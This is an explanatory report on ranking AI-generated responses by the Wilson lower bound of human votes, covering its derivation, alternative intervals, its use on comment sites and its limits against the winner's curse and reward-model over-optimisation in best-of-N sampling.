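# Ranking AI responses by the lower confidence bound of human votes, and its effect on over-optimisation

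## Background: choosing one response from many by human votes

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so entering the same prompt several times produces different answers. A common way to choose which answer to show, store or train on is to let people vote and take the one with the best result. But answers rarely get equal numbers of votes, and the one with the highest approval rate is often one that hardly anybody rated. A standard way to avoid favouring answers with few votes is to score each answer by a lower confidence bound, which is an estimate minus an allowance for its uncertainty. For yes-or-no votes, the usual choice is the Wilson lower bound, the lower end of a confidence interval that Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927.

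Suppose a website has stored five answers to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" and put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each.

| Candidate response | Votes | Thumbs-up | Raw proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| B | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| C | 100 | 88 | 88% |
| D | 500 | 410 | 82% |
| E | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Ranking by the raw proportion of positive votes puts A first, but its three votes are weak evidence. If 70% of all readers would like a response, its first three voters will all like it about one time in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). At the usual 95% level, the Wilson lower bound is about 0.44 for A and 0.80 for C, so C ranks first, just ahead of D at 0.78. The web essay *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* argues for this ranking with an example in which sorting by average puts an item with 100 positive ratings and one negative below an item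 with very few ratings. According to *Improved Online Wilson Score Interval Method for Community Answer Quality Ranking* (2018), the lower bound is the usual score for ranking answers on question-and-answer sites.

N is the number of candidate responses to one prompt, which is five in the table. n is the number of votes a single response has, which ranges from 3 to 500.

Large gaps in vote counts occur in practice. On Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate them. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI note writer on the programme for three months. Its notes collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes on the same posts. Much of the difference came from timing, since earlier notes have longer to gather ratings, whatever their quality.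 On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes appeared before the AI's.

### Thumbs and pairwise choices

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down vote judges one response by itself. Evorus, a chat assistant from 2018, used such votes to choose its replies during live conversations. Each upvote from a crowd worker or a bot added 1 to a candidate reply's score, each downvote subtracted 0.5, and the system sent the reply once its score reached 0.4 times the number of active workers (*Evorus*, 2018). With ten active workers, four upvotes were enough, as were five upvotes and two downvotes. Evorus therefore counted net support rather than computing a proportion. Some systems add a middle option. Community Notes raters choose between "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" and "Not Helpful", which Li and Bakker coded as 1, 0.5 and 0.

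In a pairwise vote, a person sees two responses and picks one. The best-known collection of such votes is Chatbot Arena, where a user enters a prompt, gets answers from two anonymised models, and chooses one or declares a tie. By 2024 the site had over a million votes, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The *Guide* recommends reporting a model's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins, with a Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions. But a win rate also depends on the opponents, so a mediocre answer can win most of its comparisons against bad ones. Chatbot Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength and derives the chance that one item beats another from the difference between their strengths. The items on its leaderboard are whole AI models, so the ranking does not identify the best of several answers to one prompt.

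### Reward models and best-of-N sampling

People cannot vote on every response a model might produce. A reward model is trained on human preferences to predict how much people would like a response, so it can score responses that nobody has read.

Most reward models learn from pairwise votes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built theirs from a language model with an extra output that returns a single number. Write r(x, y) for the number the model gives to response y to prompt x. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a voter prefers response a to response b is

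P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)])).

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. Training adjusts the model so that the recorded votes become more probable under this formula. The standard method needs a winner and a loser in each pair, so it discards ties, as *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out. Thumbs votes can also train a reward model to predict the chance that a response gets a thumbs-up.

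Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way of putting a reward model to work. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write the procedure as three steps:

1. Draw N responses to the prompt independently from the language model.
2. Get the reward model's score for each.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

The procedure leaves the language model unchanged. Developers use it to answer users and to pick good responses for further training. Candidates can also be scored without a reward model. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026), for example, selects among candidates by how well they agree with one another.

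The reward model only approximates the true reward, which is what one actually wants and might be the approval a response would get if a very large number of people read it. Over-optimisation means selecting so hard on the imperfect score that the true reward stops rising, or falls, while the score still rises. In best-of-N sampling, selection pressure grows with N, since each additional candidate could be a poor response that the reward model scores very highly.

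### Voted and unvoted candidates

Whether a bound on vote counts can help depends on which responses people have voted on. Sometimes they have voted on the responses being ranked, as with the five stored answers about the sky, the replies in Evorus, or a pool of rated texts from which a developer builds training data. A best-of-N sampler, by contrast, usually works with newly generated responses that nobody has voted on, and their scores come from a reward model trained on votes on other responses.

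The Wilson bound can be calculated from a candidate's votes, which supply the proportion and count it requires. Some developers handle candidates with few votes by setting a minimum instead. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a dataset of human-written captions from the *New Yorker* cartoon contest, in which a caption needs at least 100 votes to receive a crowd label. That rule kept 11,010 of 18,750 captions and excluded the rest regardless of how well they had scored. Community Notes instead pulls each note's estimated helpfulness towards zero, with the most effect on notes that have few ratings. Li and Bakker warn that this puts AI notes at a disadvantage when they arrive late.

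An unvoted candidate has n = 0, so its raw proportion would be zero divided by zero. If we set the lower bound to zero in that case, all N fresh responses tie. The reward model's output does not supply the missing count either. The same score of 2.1 may rest on thousands of votes on very similar answers, or be extrapolated from votes on answers that look nothing like this one. One can still apply the Wilson bound earlier, to decide which voted responses go into a training set. One can also try to estimate how uncertain the reward model is about each fresh response and subtract an allowance for that. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) takes up this idea for best-of-N sampling under the name of pessimism. But this uncertainty is a property of a trained model, and counting votes on the candidate does not measure it.

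A text can start without votes and gain them later. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of X's own Community Writer, the largest AI writer on Community Notes. For each post, it draws up to three candidate notes from each of two language models. A small classifier trained on contributors' past ratings then picks the best note from each set. This is best-of-N sampling with N = 3, on texts that have no votes. Notes that pass some further filters go up for rating and begin to collect votes, though often not many. Of the notes on Community Notes still without a verdict, 54% have fewer than ten ratings, and ten is in effect the minimum for a "Helpful" verdict. A lower bound calculated from votes could help with those notes, but it could not have helped the classifier choose among three drafts that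 had no votes yet.

Both situations also occur within one training process at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. *MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes a small language model that writes settings for the software that recommends products to each user. In an early stage of training, the developers run several candidate settings for the same request and compare the resulting product lists with what the user clicked on, put in the cart and bought over the next two days. They count how often each setting beats the others for that user, with a tie as half a win, and use the setting with the highest Wilson lower bound as the training example. In a later stage, the language model proposes up to 32 new settings per request. These have no record of wins, so a reward model trained on past clicks and purchases scores eight of them, without a lower bound. The developers name "uncertainty-aware filtering"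 of the reward model's estimates as future work, because training might otherwise exploit estimates where the reward model has seen little data.

### The direct evidence

A non-exhaustive literature search in late 2026 found no published experiment that applies a Wilson bound to human votes in best-of-N sampling of language-model responses. Two systems are similar, but neither tests this method directly.

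MARS applies the Wilson lower bound to a language model's outputs, but its "votes" are matches with shoppers' behaviour, and most of the lists it compares were never shown to anyone. The developers did not test the Wilson bound against a plain win rate. Their online comparisons cover the stages of training, the method of learning from preferences and the choice of reward score, so it is unknown how much the bound contributed. They modestly call the score a "conservative ranking heuristic". Because the comparisons overlap in their data, the 95% confidence level does not have its usual meaning.

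*MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to a direct test. It describes a shared memory for AI agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. Agents extract short records from past attempts, such as a rule to clean an object before putting it away, and each later attempt counts for or against a record. A record enters the shared memory if its Wilson lower bound reaches 0.35. When Liao and colleagues replaced the bound with the raw proportion at the same threshold, 736 records entered instead of 426, and the agents' success rate was lower by 2.27 percentage points in familiar room layouts and 1.43 points in new ones.

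This evidence is encouraging but thin. The votes are automatic outcomes of attempts, with no people involved, and the task is to admit records to a store, not to pick a single winner. The comparison also used one fixed snapshot of the agents' experience. In the main experiments with the same language model, success rates varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.82 points in familiar layouts and 1.45 in new ones, about as much as the gain. There is also reason to doubt that the gain came from excluding records with very little evidence. With the settings that Liao and colleagues chose, a record with one success and no failures has a lower bound of 0.27, so it fails a threshold of 0.35 but would pass one of 0.25. When they lowered the threshold to 0.25, the memory grew back to 735 records, almost exactly its size under the raw proportion, and success rates hardly changed. If such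 records had caused the raw proportion's two-point shortfall, readmitting so many of them should have noticeably lowered success rates.

So the answer has to come from neighbouring fields. Statistics covers how the bound behaves for a given number of votes, and bandit theory, the study of choosing among options with uncertain rewards, covers when caution helps. The rest of the evidence comes from experiments on related selection problems. Some measure over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling directly, with a reward model as the scorer. Others concern the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest of many noisy estimates to be an overestimate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses this effect in AI systems that repeatedly adopt whichever change to themselves scored best.

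## How the Wilson lower bound is computed

An unknown share p of all potential readers would like a response. If X of the n voters give a thumbs-up, the raw proportion p̂ = X/n (read "p-hat") estimates p. The Wilson interval contains the values of p that are reasonably compatible with p̂, and its lower end is the score used for ranking. The calculation assumes that the voters are a random sample of readers and vote independently.

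### Deriving the formula

Under that assumption, p̂ differs from p only by chance. The typical size of the difference is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). If half of all readers like a response and ten of them vote, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/10) = 0.158, so any result between about 34% and 66% would be unsurprising.

A value of p belongs to the Wilson interval if p̂ lies within z standard errors of it:

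|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a response has 7 thumbs-up from 10 votes, and z is 1.96. If p were 0.50, the observed 0.70 would be 1.26 standard errors away, so 0.50 is in the interval. If p were 0.40, the standard error would be 0.155 and the observed 0.70 would be 1.94 standard errors away, so 0.40 is just inside the interval. If p were 0.39, the distance would be 2.01 standard errors, so 0.39 is outside it. The lower bound is therefore between 0.39 and 0.40.

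Some algebra replaces this trial and error:

1. Square both sides: (p̂ − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n.
2. Multiply out and collect the powers of p: (1 + z²/n)p² − (2p̂ + z²/n)p + p̂² ≤ 0.
3. The left side is a parabola in p that opens upwards, so it is negative between its two roots. The roots are the ends of the interval, and the quadratic formula gives them.

The smaller root is the Wilson lower bound:

L = [p̂ + z²/(2n) − z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

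For 7 out of 10, the lower bound is (0.700 + 0.192 − 0.343)/1.384 = 0.397. Changing the minus sign before the z to a plus gives the upper bound, 0.892.

The term after the minus sign allows for uncertainty. Inside its square root, p̂(1 − p̂)/n is the usual estimate of the variance of a proportion, and z²/(4n²) keeps the allowance above zero even when all the votes agree. The other two terms, z²/(2n) in the numerator and z²/n in the denominator, move the middle of the interval from p̂ towards one half. The three z² terms shrink as votes accumulate, and with hundreds of votes L is close to p̂ minus z ordinary standard errors.

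### Why the textbook interval fails

Most introductory textbooks give a simpler interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval:

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wald interval differs only in using the standard error at the observed p̂, whereas Wilson's method recalculates it at each candidate value of p. Using p̂ makes the algebra trivial, but the result is badly misleading when voters agree. For 2 thumbs-up out of 2, p̂ is 1, so p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, the interval has no width, and its lower bound is 1.00. A response with 100 thumbs-up out of 101 gets 0.97, so ranking by the Wald bound puts the response with two votes first, as ranking by the raw proportion does.

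Wilson's method avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. If p were 0.5, the standard error for two votes would be 0.354, and a unanimous result would be only 1.41 standard errors away. That is close enough for the interval to include 0.5, and it extends down to 0.34.

The Wald interval is also unreliable when votes are divided. Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true p. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, averaged the coverage of nominal 95% intervals over all values of p. With five observations, average coverage was 64.1% for the Wald interval and 95.5% for the Wilson interval. With 100 observations, the figures were 92.2% and 95.1%. Even in a large sample, the Wald interval's coverage can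 be well below 95% for a particular p. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that with 100 observations, its coverage is 95.2% if p is 0.106 but 91.1% if p is 0.107.

Wilson's interval is also less reliable when p is close to 0 or 1. Agresti and Coull found that with ten observations, its coverage drops to 83.5% when p is 0.018 or 0.982. This matters little for ranking. At 0.982, the error is in the upper end of the interval, which the ranking doesn't use. At 0.018, the lower bound is slightly too high when a response that almost everyone dislikes happens to get one thumbs-up, but that response still ranks near the bottom.

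### Two ways to read the formula

The formula is easier to remember in terms of imaginary votes. The centre of the interval, halfway between its ends, is

(X + z²/2) / (n + z²)

The centre of the Wilson interval is the proportion of positive votes after adding z² imaginary votes, half of them positive and half negative. With z = 1.96, z² is 3.84, or about two thumbs-up and two thumbs-down. For 7 positive votes out of 10, the centre is 8.92/13.84 = 0.64. Adding these votes moves the centre a lot for a response with three real votes, but hardly moves it for one with 500.

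When every vote is positive, the whole lower bound simplifies to

L = n / (n + z²)

For a response with three thumbs-up and no thumbs-down, the Wilson lower bound equals the plain average after adding 3.84 imaginary thumbs-down, which is 3/6.84 = 0.44.

The table gives the bounds for several vote counts at z = 1.96.

| Thumbs-up / votes | Raw proportion | Wald lower bound | Centre of Wilson interval | Wilson lower bound |
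|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 2/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 3/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 7/10 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 70/100 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 100/101 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The rows for 7/10 and 70/100 have the same raw proportion, but the bound is 0.30 below it for 7/10 and 0.10 below it for 70/100. With 700 out of 1,000, the gap would be 0.03. Ten times as many votes make the gap about three times smaller because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes.

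A response with 3 thumbs-up from 3 votes still outranks one with 7 from 10, since the bound penalises small samples but does not require a minimum number of votes. Outranking a response with a good record takes more votes. Response C in the blue sky example had 88 thumbs-up from 100 votes and a bound of 0.80, and a new response would need 16 thumbs-up in a row to pass it. Whether three unanimous votes are better evidence of quality than seven out of ten depends on how good responses usually are, which this formula, unlike a Bayesian score, does not take into account.

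### Choosing z

The usual z of 1.96 gives a two-sided interval with a nominal confidence level of 95%, because 2.5% of the normal distribution's area lies more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean and another 2.5% lies equally far below it. A ranking uses only the lower bound, which is wrong only if p lies below it, so the bound's nominal confidence level is 97.5%. For a one-sided level of 95%, z should be 1.645.

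Descriptions of the method often confuse the one-sided and two-sided confidence levels. The current version of *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* recommends a z of 1.96 for a "95% chance that your lower bound is correct", but 1.96 gives a 97.5% chance. The original wording was correct. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes the earlier code, in which the user enters 0.10 for a 95% chance (a z of 1.645) and 0.05 for a 97.5% chance.

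With few votes, the bound's actual coverage can differ from even the correct one-sided confidence level. Brown and colleagues warn that skewness matters more for one-sided intervals than for two-sided ones, and *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) calls one-sided intervals the harder problem for the same reason. Suppose 43% of readers would like a response, and three of them vote. The probability that all three like it is 0.43³, or 8%, and the bound is then 0.44, which is above the true share. At z = 1.96, the bound should exceed the true share at most 2.5% of the time. It is therefore less cautious about responses with only a few votes, all favourable, than its confidence level suggests.

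For ranking, it is more useful to treat z as a setting for how heavily to penalise small samples. The next table applies four values of z to the five responses about the blue sky.

| Response | Thumbs-up / votes | z = 1.00 | z = 1.28 | z = 1.96 | z = 3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/3 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| B | 9/10 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| C | 88/100 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
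| D | 410/500 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| E | 12/20 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

C ranks first when z is between about 0.71 and 2.6. Below that range, A comes first with its three votes, and above it, D overtakes C because it has five times as many votes. At z = 3, even E, which 40% of its voters disliked, ranks above A. No statistical rule determines which of these orders is best. A developer with enough data could set aside some of the votes, rank by the rest, and see which z puts the responses that do well on the set-aside votes near the top.

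Implementations have used different values of z. The programmer amix (2013) posted a rewritten version of Reddit's ranking code with z set to 1.0, which a comment in the code equates with 85% confidence. *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (2016), a later version, uses 1.28, which gives a one-sided level of 90%. The 2013 version also contains a mistake. It takes the square root of the whole numerator, when the root should cover only part of the allowance. For 40 thumbs-up out of 60, it gives 0.81, which cannot be a lower bound because it is higher than the raw proportion of 0.67. The correct value at z = 1.0 is 0.60. Testing code copied from the web on a few known cases can catch errors like this.

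### Responses without votes

Most implementations, including the one in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, give a response without votes a score of 0. This fits the formula, which gives exactly 0 to any response whose votes are all negative. A new response therefore ties with one that 500 people all voted down, and ranks below one with a single thumbs-up and 499 thumbs-down. This does no harm if the ranking is only used to pick a winner among responses with votes, but if it also decides which responses people see, a new response may never get the votes it needs to rise.

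### Other lower bounds

Statisticians have proposed several other intervals for a proportion, and the lower bound of any of them could be used for ranking. With hundreds of votes the intervals hardly differ, but with ten or fewer the choice of interval can change the ranking.

The Clopper–Pearson bound uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. At the two-sided 95% level, it is the value of p at which a response would have a 2.5% chance of getting at least as many thumbs-up as it did. For 3 out of 3, solving p³ = 0.025 gives a bound of 0.29. The true p falls below the bound at most 2.5% of the time, whatever its value. This guarantee makes the interval wide, and Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" unless the guarantee is strictly necessary.

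The Agresti–Coull bound adds the same imaginary votes as Wilson's and then applies the Wald formula to the new totals. It is easier to calculate by hand, and its interval is never shorter than Wilson's. The two are often confused. The online statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, includes a note about this because earlier versions called Wilson's method Agresti–Coull.

The Jeffreys bound is Bayesian. Its prior for p is equivalent to half a thumbs-up and half a thumbs-down. After the prior is updated with the votes, the bound is the value that p has a 2.5% chance of falling below.

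The following table compares the bounds for the two small records from before, all at the two-sided 95% level.

| Lower bound | 3/3 | 7/10 | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.00 | 0.42 | 3/3 |
| Jeffreys | 0.46 | 0.39 | 3/3 |
| Wilson | 0.44 | 0.40 | 3/3 |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.38 | 0.39 | 7/10 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.29 | 0.35 | 7/10 |

For 7 out of 10, the Jeffreys, Wilson and Agresti–Coull bounds are within half a percentage point of each other. They differ much more for 3 out of 3, the kind of record that causes trouble when picking the best of many responses. Someone who wants short unanimous records to rank lower can switch to Clopper–Pearson, which puts 7/10 above 3/3, or keep Wilson's formula and raise z above about 2.43, which does the same.

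Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40, and Agresti–Coull for larger samples because it is simpler. They looked for short intervals with coverage close to 95%. Those criteria are sensible for reporting a proportion, but neither measures how often the top-ranked item is really the best. The recommendation therefore supports using Wilson's interval to estimate uncertainty, and only indirectly supports using it to choose a winner.

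### From a statistics journal to comment ranking

Hunsaker and Mac Lane (1973), in their US National Academy of Sciences memoir *Edwin Bidwell Wilson*, describe Wilson (1879–1964) as a "mathematician, theoretical physicist, statistician, and economist". The interval comes from his four-page note *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (Wilson, 1927), published before Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's work on confidence intervals. Agresti and Coull point out that the note also contains the idea of adding imaginary observations. Wilson remarked that people who allow two standard errors would estimate the proportion as (S + 2)/(n + 4), where S is the number of successes in n observations.

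The method reached website developers through Evan Miller's *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, published in February 2009. Miller rejects ranking by average rating and also by positive minus negative ratings. Subtracting negative ratings ranks an item with 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative ratings above one with 600 and 400, although 55% of raters liked the first and 60% liked the second. Miller also suggests using positive ratings per view in some cases, because many people who find an item mediocre don't rate it. In the formula, n would then be the number of people who saw the item.

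Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on comments, introduced the lower bound later that year as its "Best" sort order. Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic *xkcd*, explained it in a guest post that Stack Overflow quotes at length. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote can rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, since their bounds at z = 1.96 are 0.62 and 0.54. Munroe added that ranking mistakes get corrected, because many people see a comment that is placed too high and it soon gets more votes. According to Miller, Yelp and Digg also adopted the method. The forum LessWrong announced in *New best comment sorting system* that it had adopted Reddit's version for its own comments.

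Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, was more hesitant. It had far fewer votes than Reddit, since each user could cast only 30 a day, and questions rarely had more than 30 answers. Its users also lost reputation points for voting an answer down, so downvotes were probably scarcer. This matters because if nobody votes down, every answer's bound is n/(n + z²), which always increases with n, so the ranking is the same as sorting by the number of upvotes. The same would happen with AI responses if users pressed only the thumbs-up button. Stack Overflow also worried that readers would be confused to see an answer with a lower visible score above one with a higher score.

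Munroe's argument about self-correction applies only to comments placed too high. A comment placed too low is seen by few people and gets few votes, so its score stays low. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) argues that late comments are stuck for this reason, because a comment needs about 25 votes before its bound comes close to its real approval rate. If anything, it needs more, since 85% approval from 25 votes gives a bound of only 0.74 at a z of 1.28 and 0.66 at 1.96. The essay proposes showing new comments to some readers so that the comments can collect votes. The developers of Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, rejected the Wilson ranking because it doesn't account for time, which leaves early comments at the top. A developer collecting votes on AI responses can more simply show the responses in random order until each has enough votes.

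A proposal from 2018 changes the score itself. According to *Improved Online Wilson Score Interval Method for Community Answer Quality Ranking*, the lower bound buries controversial answers that many people find useful and many others dislike, and it may encourage bland ones. The proposed remedy is a weighted average of the lower bound L and a "Spotlight Index", which is an answer's number of votes divided by the number for the most-voted answer to the same question:

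Score = P × L + (1 − P) × n/n_max

The weight P lies between 0 and 1, and the 2018 proposal recommends 0.75 or more for sites that already use the Wilson bound. One variant replaces n in the index with upvotes minus downvotes. A widely disliked answer can then have a negative score and rank below answers without votes, instead of tying with them at zero.

In its basic form, however, the index rewards downvotes as much as upvotes. Suppose a sixth response about the blue sky gets 250 thumbs-up and 250 thumbs-down. With P = 0.5, it scores 0.73, while C, which 88% of its voters liked, scores 0.50. With P = 0.75, C beats the new response by 0.65 to 0.59 but ranks below D, which has five times as many votes as C and scores 0.84. This may be a reasonable trade for a forum that wants to highlight lively debate, but it brings back the influence of exposure that the lower bound was meant to limit,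 which is a problem when the goal is to choose the response that most people would like. The proposal illustrates its scores with contour plots and includes no test with users.

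## How much lucky selection the bound removes

The highest of several uncertain scores is usually too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the item's value the most. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, according to figures in *Decision System Engineering* (2026). In auction experiments, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made part of the profit that theory predicted.

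A response's raw proportion is its true approval plus the luck of who happened to vote, and the top-ranked response has usually had good luck. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a term that the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The Wilson lower bound removes much of this luck when some responses have far fewer votes than others, but none when all responses have the same number of votes. At a fixed z, it also protects less as the number of candidates grows.

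### The size of the winner's curse

The raw proportion of any one response is an unbiased estimate, which means that over many samples of voters it averages out to the true approval. The highest raw proportion in a list does not. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let W be the response with the highest raw proportion and B the response with the highest true approval. Then

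p̂(W) − p(W) ≥ p̂(W) − p(B) ≥ p̂(B) − p(B)

The first step holds because no response has a higher true approval than B, and the second because no response has a higher raw proportion than W. The right-hand side averages zero because the votes don't affect which response is B. The left-hand side is the amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality, so this overstatement averages zero or more.

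If N responses all have the same true approval p and the same number of votes n, the average overstatement is roughly

κ(N) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error from the previous section. κ(N) is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and about 2 for thirty. Suppose 70% of readers would like each of ten responses, and 25 people vote on each. The standard error is 0.092, so the winner's approval among voters will be about 84%. With 100 votes on each response, it will be about 77%.

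The winner's score is overstated most when the responses are equally good. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* gives the example of choosing among three options with evenly spaced true values. When the true values are equal, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. When they are one standard error apart, the overstatement is 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time. At three standard errors apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave only 0.22 for a spacing of one standard error because of a mistake in the simulation, and Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures.

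Overstatement is also smaller if the same people vote on every response, because a generous group of voters then raises all the scores together, which does not help any one response to win. Ben-Haim reproduces a simple example from the 2006 paper, in which two equally good options each get an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. At least one estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if the errors are always the same. In the second case, the winner's score is right on average.

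*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overstating the winner's quality from regret, the loss from not choosing the best option. With ten equally good responses, the overstatement is 14 points but the regret is zero, since any choice would have been as good. Only regret matters when choosing a response to show to users. Overstatement matters when someone reports the winner's approval or uses it to decide whether the winner is good enough.

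### When some responses have few votes

For a response that 70% of readers would like, the standard error is 0.26 with three votes and 0.05 with 100. Ranking by raw proportion therefore tends to put responses with few votes at the top and bottom.

*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) describes the same pattern in school results. Among 1,662 Pennsylvania schools with fifth-grade reading scores, the smallest 3% made up 12% of the top 50 and 18% of the bottom 50, while average scores hardly changed with school size. Small schools were overrepresented at both ends because good and bad luck average out less when there are fewer pupils. Advocates of small schools had used figures like the top-50 share to argue for splitting up large ones.

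To see how much the Wilson bound helps, suppose there are 20 weaker responses with three votes each and one better response with 60 votes. 60% of readers would like each weaker response, and 75% would like the better one. A weaker response gets three thumbs-up with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, so the probability that none of the 20 does is 0.784²⁰, or less than 1%. About 99% of the time, at least one weaker response has a perfect score and ranks above the better one by raw proportion. The top-ranked response then shows 100% approval, although only 60% of readers would like it.

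At z = 1.96, the highest Wilson lower bound a response with three votes can have is 0.44, when all three are thumbs-up. The better response will typically have about 45 thumbs-up out of 60, with a bound of 0.63. It would lose only if it got 33 or fewer, which happens about six times in 10,000, so in this case the bound removes almost all of the lucky selection.

The next table repeats the calculation with more votes on each of the 20 weaker responses. It shows how often one of them comes first, with ties broken at random.

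| Votes on each weaker response | Wrong winner by raw proportion | Wrong winner by Wilson lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 97% | 12% |
| 10 | 92% | 27% |
| 20 | 73% | 27% |
| 60 | 30% | 30% |

When the weaker responses have ten votes each, the bound still prevents about 70% of the mistakes that the raw proportion makes, but when they have 60 it prevents none. Surprisingly, the bound makes more mistakes when the weaker responses have more votes. Its near-perfect result with three votes comes from its ceiling of n/(n + z²), which is the score for a perfect record. At ten votes the ceiling is 0.72, so a weaker response that gets ten out of ten usually wins, and one that gets nine out of ten (0.60) wins if the better response has been a little unlucky.

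The example also favours the bound, because the best response is the one with the most votes. If a response with three votes were the best, the same ceiling would limit its score.

### When all responses have the same number of votes

When developers deliberately collect votes, they often ask the same number of people to rate each response. Ranking by the Wilson lower bound then gives the same order as ranking by the raw proportion.

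The proof follows from the definition of the bound. L is the value below p̂ that lies exactly z standard errors away from it:

(p̂ − L) / √(L(1 − L)/n) = z

The left side rises as p̂ rises. It falls as L rises, because its derivative with respect to L is a negative multiple of L(1 − p̂) + p̂(1 − L). So if two responses have the same n and z, the one with the higher p̂ must have a higher L for the left side to equal z. This is true for every positive z, so choosing a more cautious z doesn't change their order.

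A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the topic, makes a similar point about uncertain estimates in general. If all the options are equally uncertain, correcting for the curse should change how good we expect the chosen option to be, but usually not which option we choose.

With equal vote counts, the winner's quality depends on how much of its lead is real. Hu and Tang, in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula that animal breeders use to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. Let s be the standard deviation of true approval among the candidates and e the standard error of each score. If both are roughly normal and the errors are independent, the winner's average lead over the average candidate is

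κ(N) × √(s² + e²)

and the share of this lead that is real is

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

Take ten responses whose true approval averages 70% with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 25 votes each, the winner will show about 91% approval. About 54% of its 21-point lead over the average is real, so its true approval is about 81%. With 100 votes each, the lead is 17 points, of which 14 are real, and the winner's true approval is 84%. Knowing every response's true approval would raise this only to 85%. Quadrupling the votes therefore raises the winner's true approval by three points and reduces the overstatement from about ten points to three. Ranking by the lower bound picks the same winner as ranking by observed approval, because every response has the same number of votes.

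### When there are many candidates

At z = 1.96, a response with six thumbs-up out of six has a lower bound of 0.610, so it ranks just above one with 70 out of 100, which has a lower bound of 0.604. A response that only half of all readers would like has a 1 in 64 chance of getting six out of six, so this is a minor risk when there are only a few candidates. But the chance that at least one such response gets six out of six is 22% among 16 of them, 64% among 64 and 98% among 256.

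Best-of-N sampling can generate another few hundred candidates much faster than people can vote on them, so the likely result is a long list of responses with a few votes each. Any of the N lower bounds could be too high, and the developer picks the highest. If 64 bounds each have a 2.5% chance of being too high (the nominal rate at z = 1.96) and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is too high is 80%.

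A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a small example of lucky selection. One box has an almost exact label of 50 coins. Nine other boxes each contain 45 coins, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest label is 60. The commenter calls the necessary adjustment a "correction for multiple comparisons", the statistical term for methods used when testing many hypotheses at once.

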